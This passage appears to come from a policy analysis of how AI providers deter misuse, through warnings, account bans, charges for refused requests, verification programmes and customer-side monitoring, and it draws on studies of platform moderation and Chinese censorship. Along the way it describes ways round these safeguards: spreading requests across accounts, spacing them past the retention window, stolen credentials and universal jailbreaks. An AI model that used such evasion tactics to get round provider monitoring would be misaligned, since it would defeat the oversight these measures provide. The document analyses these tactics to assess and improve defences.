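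The evidence is weaker for a much larger intervention on Pornhub in the United Kingdom. Aylo, the site's owner, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation*. From February 2021, a search for sexual images of children triggered a warning that such material is illegal and a referral to an anonymous support service. In March 2022 the project added reThink, a chatbot with scripted replies that offered the same help.

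Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, count about 4.4 million warnings by August 2023. The share of searches that triggered one fell by about a fifth, from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022. In a year of more detailed data, almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one. The warnings did not seem to affect searches in a persistent group of some 5,600 of the 2.2 million sessions.

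The study's design could not establish deterrence, though the evaluators interpret these figures as evidence of it. They had no data from before the first warning and no control group. They also counted browser sessions instead of people, so someone who made one banned search in a private window on each of five evenings could appear as five sessions that stopped after one warning. Sessions with a single warning averaged 25 searches, and some banned terms were ambiguous, so the warning could also have come from an innocent search.

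When the chatbot was turned off for a month in July 2023, 0.088% of searches triggered a warning. That share was higher than a year earlier, which the evaluators took as a sign that the chatbot had helped. But the project had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the shutdown.

Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for information, or about one per 1,700 appearances. The support service traced at least 68 calls and chats to the project. The intervention's effect also declined over time, most markedly after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect people got used to the message, and they suggest changing its appearance periodically.

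The randomised trials provide good evidence that a warning turns some people away from a particular site. The Pornhub evaluation adds little causal evidence, but it suggests that a small group continues despite repeated warnings.

### Learning from a block

The earlier Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gives the best estimate of how being blocked affects later behaviour. It covered comments by American adults from June to August 2022 that scored near the threshold for deletion under Facebook's rules on violence and incitement.

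The threshold did not determine every outcome. Facebook could delete a comment below it after a user report, and other systems could spare a comment above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the threshold / change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and led to 0.06 fewer later violations per user, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12 fewer violations.

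First-time offenders received a warning with the deletion but no suspension. Similar users just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next seven days. For users whose comments were deleted, that number was lower by about 0.12, or half. Deletion also reduced the number of posts and comments they wrote by 4.6, from about 13, so some of the improvement came from people writing less. Violations per 100 posts and comments also fell by about a quarter, from about 1.8 to 1.3.

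The table shows how the totals changed with longer follow-up periods.

| Days after the deletion | Reduction in comments hidden or deleted, per user | Reduction in posts and comments, per user |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 0.117 | 4.55 |
| 14 | 0.144 | 5.72 |
| 21 | 0.196 | 3.95 (not significant) |
| 28 | 0.192 | 1.99 (not significant) |

Deletion seems to have reduced rule-breaking mostly in the first week or two, though users did not make up for it later by breaking the rules more often. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect as long-lasting because the difference was still there after 28 days, but their figures are running totals, so they include the early reduction. If deletion had kept preventing violations at the first week's rate, the 28-day reduction would have been about 0.47 per user. The actual reduction was 0.19, and the top of its 95% range was 0.29.

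Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, responded about as strongly. Their violations fell by 0.11 in the first week and 0.28 over four weeks, with wide error bars. A second block can evidently still change behaviour, but this group was small and the study could not separate the effect of the deletion from that of the suspension.

Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it reduced later violations by 0.95 per thread, and by 0.88 when the researchers excluded the original author. The others probably committed fewer violations because they had one fewer hostile comment to react to. Fear of a penalty does not explain the change, since they could not see that Facebook had deleted anything. A private chat with an AI model has no other participants to benefit in this way.

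Hiding comments had no significant effect, perhaps because authors were warned only when their comments were deleted. They may change their behaviour only when they know they have broken a rule. If so, a hidden safeguard like the one Anthropic briefly used in Fable 5 would not change how users behave.

Facebook also used its classifiers to identify violations, so a user who had learned to phrase threats in ways the classifiers missed would appear to have stopped making threats.

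### When the threat of a penalty works

A simple condition describes who will respond to a warning. Let b be the benefit a person expects from a harmful request, p the chance that the provider detects and punishes it, and F the cost of the penalty to that person. The expected penalty is p × F, so the person has reason to hold back when

p × F > b

The invented figures below compare a curious user who relies on a long-standing account with an attacker who can open a new one cheaply.

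| | Curious user | Attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit of the request (b) | $1 | $500 |
| Cost of losing the account (F) | $2,000 | $20 |
| Expected penalty if p is 1% | $20 | $0.20 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter (b / F) | 0.05% | Over 100% |

Even a small chance of detection is enough to deter the curious user, who could lose saved work and a tool they need for their job. The attacker's benefit exceeds the penalty, so detecting every attempt would not be enough to deter them, but a provider can raise the penalty by making accounts harder to replace.

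A filter helps by lowering the expected benefit. If it blocks a share q of attempts, each attempt is worth only (1 − q) × b on average, and the condition becomes

p × F > (1 − q) × b

If a filter blocks 95% of attempts, each one is worth $25 to the attacker, more than the $20 account. If it blocks 99.9%, an attempt is worth $0.50, and a 5% chance of losing the account is enough to make it not worth trying. But someone who values the answer at $1 million would still expect $1,000 from each attempt, so the threat of losing an account, like the costs that deter spammers, does little to stop a person determined to build a weapon.

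Users rarely know the real chance of detection, so their restraint depends on what they believe it to be. A warning can raise their estimate without any change in enforcement, but the estimate may fall again if they ignore the warning and nothing happens. People acting on impulse may not weigh the risk, so a message that makes them pause may work better than a threat.

Self-restraint mostly removes the requests that are easiest to filter. Suppose that 900 of the example service's 1,000 daily harmful requests come from casual users and 100 from determined ones, and that the filter misses 5% of the casual requests and 55% of the determined ones, for the same total of 100 misses as before.

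| | Harmful requests | Missed by the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the warning | 1,000 | 100 |
| After it deters half of the casual requests | 550 | 77.5 |

The warning cuts harmful requests by 45%, but it cuts misses by less than 23%, and the 55 misses from determined users remain. It still helps investigators, who have fewer casual cases to sort through before they reach the serious ones.

### Lawful questions that people stop asking

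Warnings and visible monitoring can also discourage people who have done nothing wrong, which lawyers call a chilling effect. According to the support service's notes on the Pornhub project, some callers panicked after a single warning because they feared the police would put them on a watch list. Some of them may have been searching for illegal material, but someone who triggered the warning by accident could have reacted the same way.

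Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied whether people read less about sensitive subjects when they know a government may be watching. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed large-scale internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles matching terms that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", and counted their views from January 2012 to August 2014.

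Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney gives the reduction as about 19.5%, though the two averages imply 19.0%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research centre where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30%. The higher figure may come from Penney's regression, which estimates the immediate drop separately from the longer trend:

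views = β0 + β1 × month + β2 × after June 2013 + β3 × months since June 2013 + error

Here β0 is the starting level and β1 is the monthly trend before the disclosures. β2 is the sudden change in June 2013, and β3 is the change in trend afterwards. Penney found a significant immediate fall and a lasting change in the trend.

The main weakness of this design is that any other change around June 2013 can look like an effect of surveillance. Penney acknowledges that a true control group was not possible, since online surveillance potentially affects everyone. The regression instead adjusts for total traffic to English Wikipedia, which accounts for a general decline in reading but not for a decline in interest in terrorism.

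Terrorists bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, two months before the disclosures. If the attack doubled views of the 48 articles for one month, it would have raised the earlier monthly average by about 154,000 and explain 29% of the difference between the two averages. The view counts for the articles came from a different source than the site-wide totals, which covered desktop and mobile. If the two sources counted mobile readers differently, a shift to phones could have affected the result.

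*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, says the fall "coincided with" the disclosures. A before-and-after comparison can't establish more than that on its own. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid one of these topics if the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That makes some avoidance plausible, although the average is below the midpoint.

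Chatbot users might be more cautious than encyclopedia readers if they know that a company stores and reviews what they write, because they are often logged in to an account and may describe their health, work or family in detail. But they may worry less about a company than about a government.

A provider can estimate how much chilling it would accept in return for fewer misses. Suppose the example service receives a million lawful questions a day on sensitive subjects such as infections, poisons and network security. In the earlier example, the warning prevented 22.5 misses a day. If it also discouraged 1% of the lawful questions, the service would lose about 440 lawful questions for each miss prevented. If it discouraged 19%, as in Penney's comparison of averages, the service would lose about 8,400.

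If losing a lawful question is as bad as a wrongful block, the warning would be worthwhile in both cases when a miss is 10,000 times as bad, but only in the milder case when a miss is 1,000 times as bad. This comparison probably overstates the value of the warning, because the misses it prevents come from casual users, who are the least likely to cause serious harm.

Chilling is also easy to mistake for success. Suppose the service introduces a warning and daily blocks fall by 6%, from 50,000 to 47,000. Only 900 of the original blocks were harmful requests, so at least 2,100 of the 3,000 that disappeared must have been harmless. Some of the users behind those harmless requests may have reworded a legitimate question and received an answer, but others may have given up.

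A provider could test whether a warning discourages ordinary questions about medicine, chemistry or security by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing how many such questions each half asks. It could also survey people about questions they decided not to ask. If the warned group asks fewer, the provider could show the warning only when a request looks risky and state which questions on the subject it welcomes.

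## Enforcing rules through accounts, verification and customer firms

A filter that checks one exchange at a time has no information about who is asking or what the same person asked yesterday. A provider that links requests to accounts can learn more about both. It can then close an account, verify the owner's identity before allowing help with sensitive requests, or leave part of the enforcement to the firm that pays for the service.

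### What shows only across many requests

Linking requests matters most for the mosaic prompts described earlier, which split a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to someone with such a project, and a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as common in those accounts as in others. One such request is almost no evidence of harm, but n independent ones multiply the odds of harm by 1.5^n.

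| Requests seen together | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a harmful project |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,300 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 190,000 | 66% |

In practice, evidence accumulates more slowly because requests from one person are not independent. A virologist sends dozens of virology questions as part of ordinary work, so once the provider knows what the account is for, more questions of the same kind add little evidence.

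A user can also spread requests across accounts. Thirty requests split evenly among ten accounts are only three per account, which raises the probability to just 0.003% or so. To detect this, the provider has to keep the text of requests and answers, the time and account of each, and something that connects accounts, such as payment details or network addresses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention introduced with Claude Fable 5. It argues that analysing each interaction and discarding it at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts.

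Retention also helps with stolen credentials. A thief who uses a bank's account may send requests that look harmless individually but are unusual for that bank. A monitoring system can detect the change only if it has a record of the bank's normal traffic.

A 30-day retention limit can miss users who spread out their requests. If someone spaces the 30 requests evenly over 90 days, any 30-day window contains only ten of them, so the probability is 0.06%. Longer retention would make this evasion harder but would mean storing more of everyone else's private material.

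Storage is a small problem. If an exchange averages 20,000 tokens and a token takes about four bytes, the example service with 100 million exchanges a day produces 8 terabytes a day, or 240 terabytes in 30 days. Privacy is a larger problem. Anthropic reports that most enterprises it consulted understood the security reasons for retaining data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. It has since offered businesses an alternative. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to other subscribers who use its most capable models.

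### Closing accounts

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes how they hid their locations and their work. One researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude connected through virtual machines in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

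One scientist wanted help drafting a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus and study its transmissibility and immune evasion. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant any harm. It closed the accounts because they combined sensitive work with concealment.

The concealment has possible innocent explanations, which weaken it as evidence of a weapons project. Anyone in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever their purpose. Hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious, but a filter that blocks most professional biology gives honest biologists a reason to reword their requests too. Anthropic's disclosure met some scepticism, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

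Anthropic still had reasons to be cautious. When it revised Fable 5's biology filter in August, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also warned that capable actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Since a provider can rarely prove intent, it helps to have a rule against concealment, which the provider can check. The bans are easy to defend as enforcement of the access rules, but they are not evidence that Anthropic stopped a weapons project.

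A mistaken ban harms an honest user much more than a mistaken block, so a provider needs better evidence for a ban. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which pursue harmful projects. A detector that finds 80 of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others will flag about 1,080 accounts. Banning them all automatically would remove more than 12 honest users for every harmful one. But 1,080 accounts are few enough for people to review. At an hour each, which is long enough to read an account's activity over the past month, the reviews would take one person about 27 weeks.

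For a ban to work, the closed account also has to be hard to replace. If software can create new accounts automatically, the ban may delay the user by only a few minutes.

### Charging for refused requests

If refusals are free, an attacker can test thousands of wordings and pay only for the ones that get through. Anthropic therefore charges for some requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 that its classifiers block before the model writes anything. It says the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

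The charge applies to blocks for biology, distillation (using a model's output to train a copy) and the development of leading language models, the categories where Anthropic's false-positive rates are lowest. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage, so programmers whose ordinary work triggers that classifier do not pay for its mistakes. If a classifier in any category stops an answer partway, the user pays for the request and the text already shown. An answer from the fallback model costs extra, but Anthropic gives a credit for computation repeated because of the switch.

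The charges for blocked requests would be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens. At that price, 100,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $1,600, which might discourage a hobbyist or a small fraud operation, but not a state weapons programme. An honest user would pay 16 cents for a blocked request of 20,000 tokens.

Payment records may be more useful than the charge itself, because one card used on twenty accounts links them. An attacker who uses stolen credentials leaves no payment record of their own, and the victim is billed. Anthropic has not said how much the charge has reduced attacks, so its value as a deterrent is an assumption.

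### Unlocking sensitive work for verified users

A provider that verifies its users knows who is asking, which a classifier cannot learn from the text of a request. Suppose the provider considers allowing a harmful request 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Its filter should then block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 100 unverified people who ask for a certain exploit mean harm, the filter should block their requests, but it should allow the same request from verified users if only 1 in 5,000 of them, or 0.02%, mean harm.

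Anthropic's scheme for security work originally had a single level of access. An approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), limited the recipient to the uses described in the application. Anthropic would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the permission. Some work remained blocked, including building the servers that attackers use to control hijacked computers.

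In October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
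| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work | Also proof of a testing team or firm, such as an accreditation, credited discoveries or a redacted report | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

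Red Team Access covers much of the work that Anthropic's July policy for Fable 5 classed as high-risk dual use. The programme applies to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not to Fable. A verified user can still get the model behind Fable through Mythos, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A benchmark of security tasks would probably show a larger gap.

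Some requests stay forbidden at every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Approval for security work does not extend to other subjects, so a verified security researcher is subject to the same biology filter as everyone else.

Verification makes an account more valuable to a thief, so applicants must also attest to security measures. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in its seven-day life works for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. An attestation is the applicant's own statement, so it is weaker evidence than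 a public register that Anthropic can check.

A competent and honest team can meet these conditions and still be turned down because of its country or its clients. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company also considers the laws under which an organisation operates, the chance that someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

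Applicants also give up some privacy. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A person applying for an organisation may have to do the same. The programme normally requires data retention because Anthropic monitors members for misuse. The main exception is that organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention.

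### Schemes for biology, and OpenAI's equivalents

In August, Anthropic promised professional biologists a separate way to access its most capable models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Biologists who use Mythos models also accept the 30-day retention that those models require by default.

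OpenAI asks more of biologists than of most security professionals. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before it grants them a less restricted version of its services. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

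The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limit customers to legitimate research that they described in their application and that their institution authorised. Vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching can qualify. Customers must also give formal assurances about their participation. A scientist without an institution has no obvious way to qualify, even with a harmless project.

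OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work, in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity, firms could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a smaller, invitation-only programme. The structure resembles Anthropic's, with an identity check for ordinary defensive work and closer selection of users for riskier work.

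The stricter treatment of biology makes sense if a miss there could do far more damage. It also reflects what institutions can vouch for. A university can confirm that a laboratory has a biosafety committee and an approved project, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may do valuable security work without an employer.

### Objections from users

An engineer who blogs as ./techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he worked on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he objects to waiting several business days for approval, giving up any exemption from data retention and sending a company his passport, with no guarantee of being accepted. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the fix.

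Some of these burdens are smaller than he suggests. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, although its October target for all applications was seven business days. Organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. But a person who needs to fix a flaw today cannot wait two days, and Anthropic advises that everyday secure development should not require the programme.

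In April 2026, before the tiers existed, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared Anthropic would store their data from identity checks or use it for other purposes. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. This limits how many companies hold the documents, though users still have to trust Persona's security.

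The engineer also points out that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This matters less the further those models lag behind the filtered ones. By Anthropic's "high-uplift" test, blocking the engineer's request mainly hindered a defender, since GLM 5.3 could also deal with the flaw. If only the leading model can find a flaw, the application process does withhold a useful capability from attackers.

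### Monitoring that leaves the data with the customer

Large companies objected to retention for a different reason. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to control who sees their records, and adding a supplier that stores them means new contracts, notices to clients and audits. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it says it designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that EFS entered public beta in November 2026.

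The customer stores its requests and answers in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When they find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

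EFS works alongside the output filter. Anthropic says EFS leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the classifiers still block individual requests while EFS looks for patterns across them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers still have to retain data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they choose where and how to store it. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026.

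Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but a customer that keeps the data in its own cloud takes on the costs of storing and moving it, and needs people to investigate alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says security chiefs are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. If a firm sends a million exchanges a day and the system flags 1 in 100,000, the firm will receive ten alerts a day. At half an hour each, investigating them would take five hours, which a bank can manage more easily than a company of twelve people.

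Whether the firm will act on an alert depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen the firm's credentials, the firm will want to stop the misuse. If an employee is responsible, the firm usually has good reasons to investigate, and it knows much better than Anthropic what the employee is supposed to be doing. But if the firm's management approves of the misuse, the alert only warns them that Anthropic's system has detected it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any duty for the firm to report what an investigation finds.

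### Evidence from Danish tax returns

Tax authorities also depend on private firms for much of their information. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it chose taxpayers at random from both groups and sent them letters threatening an audit.

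The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported to the tax authority. On income that only the taxpayer reported, people hid roughly 40%. The threatening letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on the income reported by third parties, where there was little left to correct.

The comparison between kinds of income was not randomised. Self-employed people differ from employees, and their income is harder to measure, so some of the gap may have other causes. But the letters were randomised, and their effect fits the same explanation. Most Danes paid the tax on their wages because they had little opportunity to hide them, and many of those who could hide income did so.

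The Danish results support EFS as a check on employees and thieves, but give little reason to expect it to restrain a dishonest firm. An employee cannot edit the log of what they asked Claude, and someone else reviews it, so the log works like an employer's report of wages. But the firm reviews alerts about its own conduct, which is closer to income that a taxpayer reports alone. Ordinary retention, where Anthropic can review the data itself, is better for restraining a dishonest firm.

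The letters suggest a partial remedy. Anthropic could agree with each customer to plant simulated incidents in the customer's traffic at random times, as companies already do with fake phishing emails, and check whether the customer responds. If a firm handled 30 out of 30 planted incidents properly, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than about 10% of similar incidents. These tests would reveal a careless firm, but a dishonest one could pass every test and still ignore alerts about its own projects.

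### Evidence from Chinese websites

Chinese websites police their users because the state holds the sites responsible for what users post. This policing is separate from the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted about 1,200 posts with randomly assigned content, and recorded which ones appeared. They also set up their own social media site in China, rented the software that such sites use, and asked the software's customer support how to meet the censorship requirements.

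Sites were more likely to censor posts about events that could lead to protests or other collective action, but they generally published criticism of leaders and policies. About two thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review before publication. The software offered many filtering methods, and sites used different combinations. King and colleagues conclude that letting sites choose their methods encourages firms to compete and innovate in censorship.

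The experiment randomised the content of posts, not the liability of websites, so it cannot show how much less the sites would censor without the threat of punishment. It does show that a government can get thousands of private firms to enforce a rule without reading each post itself. That enforcement can be crude: automated review held back posts that supported the government as well as posts that opposed it, because both contained the same keywords.

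### When firms block too much or too little

A firm that sets its own threshold considers the costs it bears, which can differ from the costs to everyone. The table applies the earlier formula to two such firms, using invented amounts. One is a website that risks a fine for leaving up a forbidden post, and the other is a customer of an AI provider deciding whether to act on an alert.

| | Website liable for posts | Customer reviewing its own alerts |
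|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of a wrongful block to the firm | $1 | $1,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful block to everyone | $100 | $1,000 |
| Cost of a miss to the firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of a miss to everyone | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold that suits the firm | 0.01% | 9% |
| Threshold that counts all costs | 1% | 0.1% |

The website over-complies by removing posts that have between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of breaking the rules, although leaving them up would be better overall. It does this even though the fine exactly matches the harm, because it loses only $1 from a wrongful removal while its users lose the other $99. The customer, by contrast, ignores alerts it should act on, because it bears the full cost of interrupting its staff but only 1% of the harm from a miss.

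EFS sends alerts to customers but doesn't make them liable in the way Chinese websites are, so firms that face no other pressure are more likely to do too little than too much. Banks and hospitals, which were among the customers that helped design the scheme, also face pressure from their regulators, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of how a less regulated firm would behave.

Over-compliance is more likely in the Cyber Verification Program, where penalties apply to the whole organisation. If an organisation in Anthropic's Console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 approved users, every workspace loses the program's access until the number is back within the limit. Every administrator counts towards the limit. A cautious manager will therefore leave some seats empty and may refuse access to a colleague who qualifies.

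The programme's rules on serving clients create a similar incentive. An organisation's approval normally covers only its own systems, and the organisation needs separate permission for each service it sells. In an approved "managed service", the firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report. The client never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic has also begun to approve some defensive products that clients cannot direct, but it does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval can be removed from the programme.

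These rules put a named firm between the model and people Anthropic has not verified. A security company whose main business depends on the programme could lose far more from one bad client than it earns from any single contract. It will probably turn away clients who are hard to check, such as small companies and foreign activists, even when their requests are legitimate. Anthropic's false-positive rate will not include those refusals, because the requests never reach its filter.

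A provider can reduce this pressure by basing penalties on the firm's conduct instead of the outcome. If a firm that properly checked a client and recorded the check were sure to keep its access even if that client had deceived it, it would have less reason to refuse every client it was unsure about. The provider could also ask firms to report how many clients they turn away and to offer an appeal, so that wrongful refusals have consequences for the firm too.

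## Why barriers that can be got round still stop most people

Determined people can get past most of the barriers described so far. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and a user whose request is blocked can switch to another model. People can also get past China's internet censorship, but it still keeps most of the population off the foreign websites it blocks. Researchers' explanation for this applies to some kinds of AI misuse much better than to others.

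### Friction as a tax

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts asks why a government would use censorship that people can get around. She distinguishes three methods. Fear threatens people with punishment, friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, and flooding buries it under distractions. China aims fear mainly at journalists, activists and others with a large audience, and relies on friction for everyone else. The best-known example of friction is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their traffic through another country, can get past it.

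Roberts compares friction to a tax. It works because most demand for information is elastic, meaning that a small increase in cost makes people consume much less of it. One way to write the argument is that a person crosses the barrier only if

v − s > k

where v is what the blocked material is worth to them, s is the value of the best alternative on their own side, and k is the cost of crossing in time, money and bother. If a foreign news article is worth 50 cents to a reader and a domestic one 40 cents, even a 20-cent barrier is enough to keep the reader at home. A crisis can raise v suddenly. After a chemical explosion in the city of Tianjin in 2015, many more people than usual used VPNs for a few days.

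Few people normally cross China's Great Firewall, according to a 2015 survey of urban residents. Of those surveyed, 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of these users knew that the Firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Only 5% of all respondents had ever crossed it, or about one in six of the 31% (0.60 × 0.52) who knew they could. Those who knew but hadn't crossed mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome. Very few said they were afraid, according to Roberts (2017), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

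Twitter use fits the same pattern. Roberts and William Hobbs estimated from location-tagged posts that in 2014 about 0.026% of internet users in mainland China posted on Twitter each day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where it was not blocked. Only 39% of the mainland Twitter users had set their accounts to Chinese, so many were probably foreigners or people who had lived abroad.

### What happened when access was free

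Low use of VPNs could be due to their price and the effort of setting them up, or to a lack of interest in what lies beyond the Firewall. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang separated these explanations by making access free and easy. According to their 2018 working paper, they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already had a way past the Firewall. They gave a random two thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

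Only 53% of the students who were offered just access to a tool for bypassing censorship activated it, despite six reminders, while 86% of students who won a free account on a Chinese video site activated it within a week. About 14% of those who activated the bypass tool soon stopped using it, and fewer than 5% of the remaining users regularly read foreign news. Those regular readers were at most about 2% of the students offered access alone (0.53 × (1 − 0.14) × 0.05).

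Fear of surveillance is unlikely to explain this. The students had been told the service logged their browsing, but 77% of the men and 62% of the women in the study used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They had little interest in political news, so for most of them v − s was close to zero and lowering k made no difference.

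That indifference could be overcome. Some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. They then received four quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers they could find through the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. These students began reading the site for about 5.6 minutes a week. During the 14 months after the quizzes ended, they read it for 4.4 minutes a week more than students who had received only access. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep the service. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. A barrier that depends on indifference can therefore fail if people are given a good reason to cross it.

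### The Instagram block

China gave millions of people a reason to get round its censorship on 29 September 2014, when it blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Roberts and Hobbs found that the block reduced Instagram use but also led people to download VPNs. They believe there were millions of downloads. In their sample, the number of people posting from mainland China each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who remained had to be using a VPN or something similar. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

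Once people had a VPN, they could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. The number of Twitter accounts created in mainland China rose more than 600% that day. Almost 80% of the accounts the new users first followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The protests alone probably don't explain the rise in Twitter use, because it began with the block, three days after the protests started, and there was no similar rise in Hong Kong.

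Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The main obstacle to using a VPN is finding one and setting it up, so people who have done this for Instagram can read about Tiananmen with almost no extra effort. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for getting round the block. They suggest that China may have slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright so that users would leave gradually. In the months after the Instagram block, VPNs became harder to use in China.

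The effect was still visible three years later, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017. Among the Twitter users who discussed him then, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups that week had been about six times the normal rate, so each newcomer was about half as likely as a typical new user to join the discussion.

### Age checks in Britain

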